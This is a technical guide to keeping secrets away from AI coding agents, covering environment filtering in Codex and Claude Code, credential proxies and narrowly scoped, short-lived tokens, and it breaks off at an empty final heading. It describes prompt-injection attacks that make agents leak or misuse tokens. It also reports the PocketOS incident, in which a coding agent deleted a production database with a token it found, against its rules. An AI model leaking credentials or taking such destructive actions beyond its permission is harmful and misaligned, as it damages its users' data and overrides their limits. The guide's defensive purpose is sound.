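Codex's setting is called `shell_environment_policy`. It applies five steps in order, each to whatever the previous one left:

1. `inherit` picks the starting set. `all` copies the whole parent environment, `core` copies a few basics such as `PATH` and `HOME`, and `none` starts empty.
2. The default name filter removes every variable whose name contains KEY, SECRET or TOKEN, in capitals or not. Setting `ignore_default_excludes` to `true` skips this step.
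3. Exclusions remove further names or patterns that the user lists, such as `AWS_*`.
4. `set` adds variables whose values the user has written into the configuration file.
5. An allowlist, if the user has made one, removes everything that isn't on it.

This order comes from OpenAI's *示例配置*, the Chinese-language edition of its sample configuration, from early September 2026. Accounts of the defaults conflict. In *Codex CLI Shell Environment Policy*, Vaughan (2026) reported in April that Codex starts from `all` and then applies the name filter automatically, and OpenAI's *Sample Configuration* listed the same defaults in June. The September Chinese edition also lists `all` as the starting point, but it lists `ignore_default_excludes` as `true` by default, which means no name filter. The June version of OpenAI's *Configuration Reference* describes each setting but gives none of these defaults.

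OpenAI may have changed the default over the summer, or it may have corrected its documentation. If the September edition is right, a developer who leaves the defaults alone passes every secret in her shell to every command. Explicitly setting `ignore_default_excludes` to `false` turns the filter on whatever the default is. The September sample includes this line, so anyone who copies the whole sample gets the filter.

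In the June edition, explicit values defined under `set` "always win", but in the September edition an allowlist can remove them, so a variable defined under `set` also has to be on the allowlist.

A repository can include its own Codex settings, which Codex loads once the user trusts the project. OpenAI lists the settings that a project's file can't override, including the model provider and its login. The list doesn't include `shell_environment_policy`, so a trusted repository can apparently loosen the filter. The agent can't easily do this itself, because Codex's default sandbox makes an existing `.codex` folder in the project read-only.

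### Seven variables through the filter

Suppose the developer's shell contains the seven variables below. `DATABASE_URL` is the connection string for her tests and includes the password. The command-line tools for PostgreSQL, a common database, look for a password in `PGPASSWORD`. `MONKEY_PATCH` is a harmless switch that the test suite reads. The last column shows an allowlist of `PATH`, `HOME`, `DATABASE_URL` and `MONKEY_PATCH`. Both allowlist columns assume that the name filter is off.

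| Variable | Name filter only | Allowlist of `PATH` and `HOME` | Allowlist for this task |
|---|---|---|---|
| `PATH` | kept | kept | kept |
| `OPENAI_API_KEY` | removed | removed | removed |
| `GITHUB_TOKEN` | removed | removed | removed |
| `AWS_ACCESS_KEY_ID` | removed | removed | removed |
| `DATABASE_URL` | kept | removed | kept |
| `PGPASSWORD` | kept | removed | removed |
| `MONKEY_PATCH` | removed | removed | kept |

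The name filter removes the three variables that look most like credentials. (`AWS_ACCESS_KEY_ID` only identifies a key for Amazon's cloud, but the filter would also remove the matching secret, `AWS_SECRET_ACCESS_KEY`.) It misses both database passwords because neither name contains any of the three words. It also removes `MONKEY_PATCH` because "monkey" ends in "key".

Exclusions can block only the variables that somebody has thought of. Vaughan recommends a list of 13 patterns that includes `DATABASE_URL`, `PGPASSWORD` and anything containing `PASSWORD`. That list would still let through a database address called `MONGODB_URI` or a GitHub token called `GITHUB_PAT`, and so would the name filter. According to the documentation of *koda-sandbox 0.3.1*, an open-source sandbox library, lists of forbidden names are a trap because new frameworks bring new names for their credentials. The library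 clears the whole environment and restores a fixed set of harmless variables. It then adds a few more depending on the first word of the command, so Rust's build tool gets the folder settings it needs but a command that lists files doesn't.

OpenAI's *Config basics* gives an allowlist of `PATH` and `HOME` as its example. In the developer's case this removes every credential, but the tests can no longer connect to the database. She has to decide which variables the task needs and add them by name. In the format of the September sample, the result is:

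```toml
[shell_environment_policy]
inherit = "all"
ignore_default_excludes = true

[shell_environment_policy.filters]
"PATH" = "include"
"HOME" = "include"
"DATABASE_URL" = "include"
"MONKEY_PATCH" = "include"
```

Setting `ignore_default_excludes` to `true` turns off the name filter. The filter has to be off here because it runs before the allowlist, which can only keep variables that are still there. With the filter on, `MONKEY_PATCH` would be removed even though the developer had listed it. The starting set also has to be `all`, because `core` would drop the database address before the allowlist is applied. An allowlist of exact names makes the name filter unnecessary, but one with broad patterns such as `AWS_*` could let secrets through.

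Mistakes in an allowlist are easier to notice than mistakes in a denylist. A program usually fails if the allowlist omits a variable it needs, so somebody investigates. If a denylist omits a variable that holds a password, the agent's commands can see the password but everything still works, so nobody has a reason to look. This makes an allowlist the better choice for an agent that runs other people's code, even though it takes longer to set up.

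Vaughan describes tools that fail when Codex removes `GITHUB_TOKEN` but report only an authentication error, which can make the cause hard to find. A developer might then put the token under `set`, which restores it but also stores it in plain text in the configuration file. An agent that gets the same error might search the disk for another credential. The project's standing instructions can list the variables that are missing on purpose, but the model may not follow those instructions.

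A filter can also work one step earlier, between the developer's shell and the harness. Bernstein, a program that launches other coding agents, passes each one a basic set of variables plus the keys for its own model provider. Codex gets `OPENAI_API_KEY`, for example, but not `DATABASE_URL` unless the user adds it. This keeps other secrets out of the harness and any process that inherits its environment. The harness still receives the provider key and passes it to the commands it runs unless it has its own filter.

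### Claude Code on a developer's machine

Claude Code users can define environment variables in a settings file as well as in the shell. Anthropic explains that Claude Code writes the values from the settings file into its own process environment, replacing any shell values for the same variables. Starting Claude Code from a clean shell therefore doesn't keep a key away from commands if the key is in the settings file.

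The settings file can't remove a variable, but it can set it to an empty string, which subprocesses inherit. The developer could blank `PGPASSWORD` this way, but not `ANTHROPIC_API_KEY` if Claude Code logs in with it, because Claude Code would lose the key too.

Claude Code's option to strip credentials from subprocesses is meant for that case, since it lets Claude Code keep the key without passing it to the commands it runs. Like Codex's name filter, the option removes only the variables it treats as credentials, so a rule that covered only provider keys would leave the database password in place. The developer can check what gets through by starting a session with made-up values and having a command list the names of the variables it received.

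### Secrets that exist only during setup

According to OpenAI, the cloud version of Codex runs each task in two phases. A setup phase installs the project's dependencies, with network access, and then the agent works, offline by default. Secrets that the user has configured for the environment are available during setup, and Codex removes them before the agent starts.

Removing the variable suits a token that the project needs only for downloading private packages. The agent can't print a variable that no longer exists, even if a stranger files a bug report asking it to. The user has also identified the secrets herself, so there is no need to guess from their names which variables are secret.

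Code that runs during setup can still steal the secrets. The malicious Nx packages ran their script during installation, which in Codex cloud would normally happen while the secrets are present and the network is open. If a setup script writes the token to a package manager's configuration file, that copy remains after the variable is removed, so the script should delete the file before finishing. This arrangement also can't supply the database password for the tests, because the agent runs them after the secrets are removed.

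### Variables in Claude Code's cloud environments

In late July 2026, according to Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments*, each Claude Code cloud session copied the user's configured values at startup into ordinary environment variables, which any command could read, including those the agent ran. The service had no dedicated store for secrets, and Anthropic advised users not to add API keys or other credentials.

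Colleagues may be able to read the values too, because on Team and Enterprise plans an administrator can create an environment for the whole organisation, and its variables reach every member's sessions. Changing a value in the configuration affects only new sessions.

A command that reads a key in one of these sessions can also send it out, because the network setting by default allows access to a long list of domains. The list includes all of `amazonaws.com`, where anyone can rent storage. In Codex cloud, by contrast, the agent has no internet access unless the user enables it.

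A setup script that writes a token to a file makes a longer-lasting copy. After the script first runs, Anthropic saves the state of the disk and starts later sessions in that environment from it for roughly seven days, so each of those sessions starts with the file. When the saved state expires, the script runs again and can write the token back.

GitHub access is an exception, because a proxy can supply the user's token from outside the session. But if the user sets `GITHUB_TOKEN` herself, the real token goes into the session, where commands can read it. Anthropic recognises that some sessions need a credential anyway, and recommends giving a GitHub token used this way a narrow scope.

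### What filtering can't cover

Filtering the variables a command inherits doesn't limit which files it can open, so an agent with no `DATABASE_URL` can still find the password in `.env`. OpenAI says Codex also stores its own login in a file, `auth.json`, unless the user chooses the operating system's keychain. Codex's permission profiles can block reads, and OpenAI provides a sample rule that denies access to every file ending in `.env`. The rule also applies to tests the agent runs, so a project that loads its settings from `.env` would need another way to get them.

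Some files can put a secret back into the environment after the filter has removed it. By default, Codex allows commands to run in a login shell, which first reads some of the user's start-up files. If one of those files sets the provider key, the command can see it again. OpenAI suggests setting `allow_login_shell` to `false` as optional hardening. The shell snapshot can also restore secrets, because Codex takes it from the developer's own shell and it can contain variables that the policy withholds from commands. Snapshots are on by default, but a developer can turn them off with the `shell_snapshot` setting and delete the existing ones.

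The harness still holds the provider key. A command can sometimes recover a filtered secret by inspecting another process that has it, as happened in the attacks on Copilot and Gemini CLI. Other open programs, such as a second terminal, may hold the same secrets. To keep commands from inspecting those processes, the sandbox has to hide them, for example by running commands under a different user account or in a container with its own process list.

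Keeping the key out of the harness's environment doesn't solve this either. With a custom model provider, Codex can get its token from a helper program, which it reruns every five minutes by default. The token doesn't have to be in an environment variable, but any agent command that can run the helper also gets the token.

Tool servers that use the Model Context Protocol get their secrets separately from the agent's shell. In Codex, each local server has its own settings for the variables it receives, and a remote server can take its bearer token from a variable the user names. If a developer removes `GITHUB_TOKEN` from the agent's shell but connects a GitHub server that uses the same token, the agent can no longer read the token but can still use it through the server's tools. OpenAI lets users list the tools a server may offer, and the September sample shows how to block one that deletes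 issues. For a local server, naming a variable to forward is safer than writing its value into the configuration, because writing the value puts another copy of the secret on disk.

Filtering also can't protect a secret that the command needs. The test suite needs the database password, and every package that runs with the tests can read it too. The developer can make a leaked password less useful by running the tests against a temporary local database. Anthropic's own example sets `DATABASE_URL` to a database on the same machine, with no password. The developer can also push the finished branch herself, so that the agent never needs the GitHub token. If the agent has to push without her, some program has to present a real token to GitHub, and if that program is the agent's own command, a filter can't keep the token from the agent.

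## Authenticating through a proxy so that the agent never holds the key

A credential proxy lets an agent use a GitHub token without holding it. The agent's commands send requests with a placeholder token or none at all, and the proxy, which runs outside the sandbox, adds the real one. A test that prints its environment, or a malicious package that searches it, can then expose at most the placeholder.

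NVIDIA recommends supplying secrets through something the agent can't access directly, and several companies now sell sandboxes that work this way. LangChain offers a proxy that does this, and Cloudflare announced one in April in *Secure credential injection and dynamic egress policies for Sandboxes* (2026).

### One request through the proxy

Suppose the agent has fixed the failing test and is ready to open the pull request. The developer runs it in Docker Sandboxes, a Docker product that gives each agent its own microVM (a small virtual machine). Docker's *Architecture* breaks an authenticated request into six steps, which in this case are:

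1. A command in the sandbox prepares a request to `api.github.com`, with the placeholder `proxy-managed` in place of the token.
2. The request leaves the microVM and reaches a proxy on the developer's machine.
3. The proxy checks that the network policy allows this destination.
4. The proxy looks up the real token, which the developer has stored in her operating system's keychain.
5. The proxy writes the token into the request's authorization header, the field that carries login details, and forwards the request to GitHub.
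6. GitHub's reply returns through the proxy to the command.

GitHub receives an ordinary request from the developer's account. The token never enters the microVM, so the agent can't paste it into a file or send it to the model provider.

In other designs the agent is configured to send its requests to the proxy's address. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a healthcare deployment where an early audit had found credentials in shell start-up files, `.env` files and configuration files that any user could read. The deployment now runs a proxy in a second container beside each agent. The agent sends its model requests to a local address, and the proxy adds the Anthropic key and forwards them. This design is simpler, but it works only for programs that let the user change the address they contact.

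### Altering encrypted traffic

Requests to GitHub travel over HTTPS, which uses the TLS protocol to encrypt everything between the client and the server. A proxy that only relays encrypted traffic can't read the placeholder, so it can't replace it. To make the replacement, a proxy has to decrypt the request first, so the client's TLS connection must end at the proxy.

A client would normally refuse such a connection because the proxy has no genuine certificate for GitHub. Servers prove their identity with a certificate signed by a certificate authority, an organisation that the client's computer trusts to vouch for websites. The documentation of microsandbox, a sandboxing tool, describes the usual workaround. The tool adds its own certificate authority to the trusted list inside the sandbox. When a program there tries to connect to GitHub, the proxy generates a certificate in GitHub's name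 and signs it with that authority. The program accepts the certificate and sends its request. The proxy decrypts the request, inserts the secret, and sends it encrypted over a second connection to the real GitHub.

Anyone who obtains the certificate authority's private key can impersonate any website to the sandbox, so the key has to stay outside the sandbox. By default, microsandbox uses the same authority for every sandbox on the machine, though users can supply separate ones.

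Programs that use certificate pinning accept only a particular certificate for a given server, so they reject the one the proxy generates. As of March 2026, Docker's *Network policies* describes a bypass mode for these programs, in which the proxy relays the encrypted traffic untouched. The proxy can still block a forbidden domain, but it can't add a credential, so the program needs a real key inside the sandbox.

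A proxy that decrypts a connection can also read everything else in it, including source code and the model's replies. In March, Docker's proxy decrypted all HTTPS traffic by default. Varlock's *Docker Sandboxes*, a later guide from the maker of a competing proxy, describes decryption for the hosts that receive credentials, so Docker may have narrowed what it decrypts.

### Tying the secret to named hosts

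The placeholder is harmless only if the proxy replaces it solely in requests to named hosts. If the proxy replaced it in every outgoing request, an attacker could plant text asking the agent to send the value of `GITHUB_TOKEN` to the attacker's server. The agent would send the placeholder, and the proxy would turn it into the real token on the way out.

Docker's *Manage credentials* lists the domains that each supported service's credentials can go to. A GitHub token can go to six domains, including `api.github.com` and `gist.github.com`, and an OpenAI key can go to four.

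OpenShell, NVIDIA's software for sandboxing agents, makes two separate checks, according to NVIDIA's *Providers*. The network policy must allow the program to reach the destination, and the credential's list must include the destination's host, port and path. For example, a developer might let her agent upload files to `uploads.example.com`. If the agent sends the GitHub placeholder there, OpenShell refuses the request because the GitHub credential's list covers only `github.com` and `api.github.com`. It also logs a security finding without recording the secret.

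In May 2026, NVIDIA's *Providers v2* still listed the second check as future work. Before NVIDIA added it, an agent could apparently send the placeholder to any destination the network policy allowed, and the proxy would deliver the real key there.

### Redirects and echoed requests

A host on a secret's list can still leak the secret, for example by replying with a redirect to another address. If the proxy follows the redirect itself and keeps the authorization header, it sends the real token to the new address. The proxy should therefore return redirects to the command. The command then makes a new request with the placeholder, and the proxy checks the new destination like any other.

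Keys in web addresses are harder to protect. Some services expect the key in the address, and OpenShell can insert it there. If the server then copies that address into a redirect, the redirect carries the real key back to the sandbox.

Servers can also echo a request, for instance in an error message. The proxy has already added the real key by then, so the agent may read it in the response. OpenShell doesn't rewrite response content, so it wouldn't remove the key. It is safest to keep any host that echoes login details off the secret's list.

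Docker's experimental "custom secrets" can also leak a key, because the proxy replaces the placeholder anywhere in a request to the chosen hosts. If the developer set up her GitHub token this way, a hijacked agent could post a public comment containing the placeholder, and the proxy would put the real token in the comment. Docker's standard method writes the token only into a header, which GitHub doesn't publish. OpenShell replaces placeholders in the body of a request only where the user has turned this on. Turning it on is reasonable for a service that needs the key in the body, but a bad choice for one that stores or publishes what the agent writes.

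### Three designs compared

The three products below all hide the key, but they differ in how far they restrict what the agent does with it.

| | Claude Code's GitHub proxy | Docker Sandboxes | OpenShell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Services | GitHub | 11 built in, plus any the user sets up | Built-in and user-written profiles |
| What commands see | `proxy-injected` | `proxy-managed` or a generated string | A generated placeholder |
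| Where the key can go | GitHub | Domains listed for the service | Listed host, port and path |
| Limits on the action | Pushes only to the current branch, API requests only to attached repositories | Destination only | Rules by program, type of request and path |

Claude Code uses a proxy for GitHub in Anthropic's cloud sessions. The Git client in the session holds a limited credential, which the proxy verifies and exchanges for the user's real GitHub token. The agent can push only to the branch it is working on, so planted instructions can't make it overwrite a different one. Through GitHub's API, it can reach only the repositories that the user has attached to the session. That limit would have blocked the GitLost attack, in which a public issue made an agent fetch data from private repositories, as long as the user hadn't attached those repositories.

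Pull requests and comments work normally, so a hijacked agent could still publish data from an attached private repository by commenting on an attached public one. The proxy can enforce these limits because Anthropic built it around GitHub's operations, and for the same reason it does not cover other services.

Docker Sandboxes mostly hides the key. Its network rules control only which destinations programs can reach, so once the developer has stored a GitHub token, any program in the sandbox can do whatever the token allows, which could include deleting a branch or reading an unrelated private repository.

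Docker's proxy has a side benefit because it overwrites the authorization header. If an attacker's planted text includes a token for the attacker's own GitHub account, the request should still go out under the developer's account. OpenShell replaces only its own placeholders, so the attacker's token would pass through unchanged wherever the network policy allowed it.

How much OpenShell restricts an agent's actions depends on its rules. One sample profile from NVIDIA lets the agent read certain projects but not delete them. The built-in GitHub profile published in May was much looser. It allowed reading and writing through `api.github.com`, which covers most of what a token can do, and limited `github.com` to reading. Only the programs `git` and `gh`, GitHub's command-line tool, could connect. A malicious Python package therefore couldn't contact GitHub directly, though it could presumably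 start `gh` to make the request.

An administrator also has to turn on a setting before OpenShell applies a profile's network rules. Otherwise, the profile only controls where the key can be sent, and the sandbox's own policy controls which actions are possible.

### The Corvic evaluation

These descriptions come from the companies that make the products, and few tests have been published. Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), who work for Corvic, tested the company's own product, Corvic Security Vault, on 27 September 2026 and reported the results in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*.

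In Corvic's design, the agent's code receives the names of the services it can use, and the vault adds the login header to requests for each service's declared host. The researchers ran two experiments inside Corvic's sandbox, one connected to GitHub and the other to FRED, a source of economic data. They wrote down the expected result of each test in advance, and all 16 tests they scored had the expected security outcome.

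The researchers searched for the key inside the sandbox, checking 20 environment variables and 12 file locations where programs often keep credentials, and found nothing. They also tried two internal addresses from which programs on cloud servers can obtain credentials. Both requests timed out after six seconds, so the addresses were unreachable during the test, but the network may not always block them.

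The other probes tested where the vault sent the key. As a positive control, a test that should succeed if the vault is working, the code requested the user's account details from GitHub without supplying a credential. GitHub returned them, so the vault must have authenticated the request.

The negative controls were requests that should not carry the key. Three public websites that repeat back whatever they receive showed no login header, and OpenAI rejected a request because it contained no credential. Both kinds of control are necessary because a sandbox with no network connection would never leak a key to the wrong site, but it would also fail to log in to GitHub.

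The FRED connection failed because the vault's settings put the key in a header, but FRED reads it from the web address. FRED returned a missing-key error. Nothing leaked, and Kenney and colleagues scored whether a connection worked separately from whether it was secure, so this doesn't count as a failure among the 16 probes. But it weakens the FRED experiment, because without a successful login, the key's absence from the echo sites' responses could also mean that the vault wasn't attaching it to anything. Only the GitHub experiment shows the vault using a key in one place and withholding it elsewhere.

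The researchers chose the probes and didn't repeat them to measure variation, so 16 successes out of 16 don't give a general success rate for Corvic, let alone for credential proxies. They searched for variable names that suggest a secret and for common token formats, which could miss an unusual key. They also didn't test redirects or a permitted host under an attacker's control. None of the echo sites should ever receive the key, so they didn't test what happens when a permitted host echoes it.

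### Misusing a key the agent can't see

Kenney and colleagues also rated eight threats before and after adding the vault. They scored likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiplied the two, so the maximum is 25. The scores are expert judgements, so a fall from 20 to 4 doesn't mean the risk is five times smaller.

They rated the threat of someone discovering a credential in the sandbox at 20 without the vault and 4 with it. The rating for a connection with more privileges than it needs fell only from 20 to 15, and the rating for prompt injection fell from 25 to 12. Whatever the exact numbers should be, the difference makes sense because the vault removes the key from the places an attacker would search, but GitHub still accepts every action the token permits.

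In the Comment and Control attack on GitHub's Copilot agent, the agent put stolen tokens in a pull request. A credential proxy would have kept those tokens out of the agent's environment, so the attacker couldn't have used them later from another computer and the owner wouldn't have had to replace them. Hiding the key is a real improvement because it limits the attack to the time when the agent is running and following the attacker's instructions. But during that time the attacker can still tell the agent to make requests through the proxy, and a few seconds is enough to publish a private file.

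The proxy can also become a confused deputy. It uses the developer's authority for any request that fits its rules, and it can't distinguish requests that came from her task from those that came from a stranger's bug report. Narrower rules reduce the authority that can be misused. Kenney and colleagues recommend that a program outside the model check the type, path and volume of each request, and that a person approve deletions, bulk exports and publication.

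The proxy in *Caging the Agents* limits the destination, rate and size of requests. The rate and size limits slow down anyone trying to copy a large database, but they don't stop a single small request to delete something.

*Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes a broker that checks a signed statement of the agent's permissions on every tool call. When one agent delegates work to another, it can pass on fewer permissions but never more. A prototype of about 160 lines of Python blocked all four attacks in the paper's own scenarios, including token theft and a compromised sub-agent. A hijacked agent could still use any permission included in the statement. The developer can also limit the token's own permissions, which protects her even if the proxy's rules are too loose.

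### Set-up, unsupported protocols and the proxy as a target

Someone has to tell the proxy where each service's key goes in a request, and Corvic's own researchers had a connection where this was set incorrectly. In NVIDIA's example, the Hermes agent sends its key for the search service Tavily in the request body, where OpenShell needs a special rule to replace it. Other agents check a key's format when they start and reject a placeholder that doesn't match. Docker offers custom secrets for these agents, with the risk described above.

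Authenticating requests to Amazon's cloud takes more work, because clients don't send the secret key. They use it to sign each request, and a signature computed from a placeholder is invalid, so OpenShell has to sign the request again with the real key. In Claude Code's cloud sessions, `GITHUB_TOKEN` holds a placeholder, so a script that uses it for anything other than requests through the GitHub proxy fails.

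The proxies in Docker Sandboxes and OpenShell add secrets to web requests but not to many other kinds of traffic. The developer's tests connect to PostgreSQL in the database's own protocol, so neither product can keep the password in `DATABASE_URL` out of the sandbox this way. A temporary database with no valuable data is still better. Proxies can also disrupt ordinary web traffic. Anthropic warns that Bun, a JavaScript tool, has problems downloading packages through the separate security proxy in Anthropic's cloud sessions.

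For SSH, which developers can also use to push code, Docker connects the sandbox to the host's SSH agent. An SSH agent is a small program, unrelated to AI agents, that holds private keys and signs login requests with them. Docker's *Isolation layers* explains that the connection is on by default and that any process in the sandbox can request a signature. As with the GitHub token, programs in the sandbox can use the key but can't copy it.

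A proxy also doesn't protect copies of a key that are already in the sandbox. Docker can give the agent a private clone of the project and make the original read-only, but the agent can still read everything in the original folder, including `.env`. Some add-ons for Docker Sandboxes let a login token pass into the sandbox unmasked. Developers who adopt a proxy should also move their secrets out of the project folder and replace any that an agent has already read.

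The proxy is an attractive target because it has access to many keys and to decrypted traffic. Kenney and colleagues cite a 2024 incident in which Hugging Face detected unauthorised access to secrets that users had stored for applications on its platform. The company advised affected users to replace their secrets, although its disclosure doesn't show that the intruders took or used every one. No agent was involved, but a single break-in at a store that holds many users' credentials puts all of them at risk.

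Where the proxy runs determines how hard it is for a hijacked agent to attack it. In Docker Sandboxes, the agent would have to break out of a virtual machine or find a flaw in the proxy. *Caging the Agents* puts only a container boundary between the agent and the proxy. According to NVIDIA, OpenShell's supervisor, which enforces the policy, runs in the same sandbox workload as the agent and starts the agent as a restricted child process. The supervisor's protection depends on those restrictions, and the attacks on Copilot and Gemini CLI succeeded because commands could inspect other processes that held secrets. The proxy's settings need protection too, because anyone who can add a host to the list of hosts that may receive a secret can have the real key sent to that host.

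## Limiting what a credential can do and how long it works

A proxy keeps a token out of the agent's hands, but the service still accepts every action the token permits. The developer can reduce the risk further by issuing a weaker token. Four properties determine how much damage a leaked or misused token can do:

- which actions it permits, such as reading files or deleting them
- which resources it reaches, such as one repository or all of them
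- how long it works
- whether a copy works on another computer

Limits on a token's actions and resources apply to anyone who uses it, including a hijacked agent. Tying the token to one computer only stops a thief from using a copy on another computer.

### Repository-hours

A rough calculation shows how much access a broad token adds up to. It multiplies the number of repositories the token reaches by the hours it works:

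- 200 repositories × 90 days × 24 hours = 432,000 repository-hours
- 1 repository × 1 hour = 1 repository-hour

The figure of 200 repositories is invented, but people do create tokens like this. *Fine-Grained Personal Access Tokens*, a guide from CCBR, a bioinformatics group at the US National Cancer Institute, tells readers to choose a 90-day expiry and access to all repositories. It also says SSH keys or GitHub apps are better in most cases.

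Shortening the broad token's life to one hour would leave 200 repository-hours of access, compared with 2,160 if the token lasted the full 90 days but could reach only one repository.

The measure counts a read-only token the same as one that can delete, and a practice project the same as a payment system. It also depends on harm building up steadily, but a thief can copy a repository in minutes, and a single write can destroy data in seconds. Finally, it leaves out renewal, and a one-hour token offers little protection if the agent can request another whenever it expires.

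### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page dates the deletion of PocketOS's production database to 24 April 2026. The company's founder, Jer Crane, reported in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the service for testing. The agent ran into a credential error and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider, using a Railway token it found in an unrelated file. The volume held the live database. The deletion took nine seconds, or 0.0025 volume-hours by the measure above.

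Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and says he didn't know it could delete anything else. PocketOS had to restore a three-month-old backup. The next morning, customers arrived at rental companies that had no record of their bookings, so Crane helped the companies reconstruct the bookings from payments, calendars and emails.

The agent had instructions from Cursor and rules from the project to avoid destructive actions, so the deletion is good evidence that written rules don't take away a permission. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model produces such an explanation after the event, so it's weak evidence of why the agent acted.

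Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, agrees with Crane that nobody told the agent to delete a database, but they disagree about the token. Crane says Railway tokens can't be restricted by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab says customers could already choose a token for a whole account, one workspace, or one project and environment, and that this token covered the whole account. He concedes that Railway's set-up process didn't make the choice obvious. When sungkhum raised the incident on Railway's forum in *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, one reply said scoped API keys would be nice, so Crane may not have been the only person to overlook the option.

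A narrower Railway token might not have saved the database. The token types Abdelwahab lists limit which resources a token can reach, and he doesn't mention one that can only manage domains. If Crane needed to change the live service's domains, a token limited to the production environment could presumably still have deleted the production volume. A token that expired soon after the domain change would have prevented the deletion. Making the token work only from Crane's computer probably wouldn't have helped, because the agent found the token there.

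A delay before permanent deletion would have helped most. Railway's dashboard already held deleted volumes for 48 hours, but its API removed them immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to the API. Railway also recovered the data, as Crane confirmed on 27 April in a post quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*.

Delaying deletions doesn't protect against other harmful changes. In *Incident Report*, a Railway user, murphycrews, says Railway's own support agent overwrote storage credentials and deployed the change without asking. Nobody appears to have verified this account, but it conflicts with Abdelwahab's statement that Railway's agent holds all destructive operations for the user to review.

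### GitHub's tokens

GitHub offers two types of personal access token, and both act on behalf of the user who created them. According to GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens*, a classic token can reach every repository the user can. A fine-grained token covers repositories belonging to one user or organisation, and the user can restrict it to particular repositories and permissions, such as reading code or writing issues. It can always read every public repository on GitHub.

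A link that pre-fills the form for a fine-grained token can set the token's lifetime to between 1 and 366 days, or to no expiry, with a default of 30 days. An organisation can set a lower maximum.

A GitHub App is a registered program with its own identity, and its tokens expire after one hour. To get one, a service signs a request with the app's private key. The service can limit the token to specific permissions and to a list of up to 500 repositories. If it sets neither limit, the token gets all the access the app has been granted, so even a short-lived token can have broad access. Anyone with the private key can keep requesting new tokens, so the key has to stay outside the agent's sandbox.

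GitGuardian found that many owners never replace leaked keys. Expiry also helps with these, because a one-hour token stops working whether or not anyone notices the leak.

### Temporary cloud credentials and workload identity

Amazon's cloud service, AWS, uses roles, which are sets of permissions that a person or program can take on temporarily. A role's credentials last at least 15 minutes and one hour by default, and the role's owner can raise the maximum to 12 hours. AWS's *Temporary security credentials in IAM* explains that AWS rejects any request made with expired credentials. The program that requests the credentials can also attach a session policy that reduces the role's permissions for that session. For example, if a role covers ten storage folders and an agent needs to read only one, the session policy can limit the agent to reading that one.

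These credentials bring less benefit if the program obtains them with a permanent key stored on the same machine, because a thief can take that key instead. Workload identity removes the need for it. The platform running the program vouches for it with a signed statement, in a format defined by a standard called OpenID Connect. For an automated job on GitHub Actions that needs access to AWS, the exchange works like this:

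1. The job asks GitHub for a statement of its identity.
2. GitHub signs a statement that includes the repository, the branch, the intended recipient and an expiry time.
3. The job sends the statement to AWS.
4. AWS checks the signature and compares the details with the conditions on the role.
5. If they match, AWS issues temporary credentials.

The project no longer has a permanent AWS key to leak. But the conditions on the role need to be exact, because if they accept any repository in the organisation, an attacker who controls the least protected one can get the same credentials. Commands in the job can also follow these steps, so an agent that doesn't need AWS should run in a job that isn't allowed to request the statement.

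A developer's laptop usually has no platform that can verify its identity, but the developer can log in through a browser instead. Abdelwahab describes a Railway server for AI tools that works this way. The user logs in and chooses which projects the tool can access, and the tool receives short-lived tokens that nobody has to save in a file.

### Tokens tied to a client's key

A thief can use any of the tokens above until it expires. A client-bound token works only for a program that also holds a particular private key. In one standard, DPoP ("demonstrating proof of possession"), the client creates a key pair, and the service that issues the token records the public key in it. With each request, the client sends the token and a freshly signed message naming the address and type of the request. The server checks that the signature matches the key in the token. Another method ties the token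 to a certificate that the client presents when it opens the encrypted connection.

If a test prints a client-bound token into a log, someone who reads the log can't use it without the client's private key. But if that key is in a file next to the token, malware can copy both. The key is safer in hardware that won't export it, or in a separate program outside the sandbox. A hijacked agent can still use the token, just as it can use a credential through a proxy.

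| Credential | Lifetime | What can narrow it | Does a copy work elsewhere? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classic GitHub token | Optional expiry | Broad scopes | Yes |
| Fine-grained GitHub token | 1–366 days, or no expiry | Owner, repositories, permissions | Yes |
| GitHub App token | 1 hour | Repositories, permissions | Yes |
| AWS role credentials | 15 minutes to 12 hours | Role and session policy | Yes |
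| Client-bound token | Set by the service | Set by the service | Only with the private key |

### A token for one pull request

Suppose the agent has to read one repository, fix the failing test and open a pull request. It needs two permissions on that repository. "Contents: write" lets it read the code and push a branch, and "Pull requests: write" lets it open the request. The developer's service could ask for a one-hour app token with these details:

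```json
{
  "repositories": ["web-app"],
  "permissions": {
    "contents": "write",
    "pull_requests": "write"
  }
}
```

The agent doesn't need permission to change the repository's settings, secrets, webhooks or deployments. It also doesn't need "Workflows: write", which allows changes to the files that define automated jobs. GitHub's template for updating code and opening a pull request includes that permission, with a note to remove it if it isn't needed. Removing it helps protect the project's secrets, which those jobs may be able to access. The agent could still edit a test script that an existing job runs, so jobs for unreviewed branches shouldn't receive valuable secrets.

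If the developer leaves out a required permission, GitHub refuses the request with a 403 error and names the permission in the response. She can therefore start with too few permissions and add what's missing.

The token above also lets the agent merge pull requests, which she probably doesn't want. According to GitHub, merging requires only "Contents: write", which the agent already has so that it can push its branch. In *PAT tokens unable to add to merge a PR*, mhemmings describes a token that could approve pull requests but couldn't set one to merge automatically until he gave it write access to the code, which he thought excessive.

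To avoid this, the developer, or a separate program she trusts, can push the branch. The agent's token then needs only "Contents: read" and "Pull requests: write", and it can't merge anything.

If the agent has to push the branch itself, she can set rules for the main branch. GitHub's *Available rules for rulesets* notes that requiring a pull request doesn't by itself require anyone to approve it, so she also has to require an approving review. GitHub's *About protected branches* describes three further settings that matter here:

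- Dismissing approvals when the code changes stops the agent from adding unreviewed code to an approved request.
- Requiring someone other than the last person to push to approve the latest changes prevents the agent from approving its own work.
- Applying the rules to administrators closes a gap in the defaults, which exempt them. The gap matters if the agent uses an administrator's token.

GitHub's free plan offers protected branches only for public repositories. On a private project without a paid plan, it is safer for someone other than the agent to push the branch.

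With the remaining permissions, the agent can still edit or close colleagues' pull requests in the same repository. With write access to the code, it can also overwrite branches that no rule protects.

### An identity for the agent

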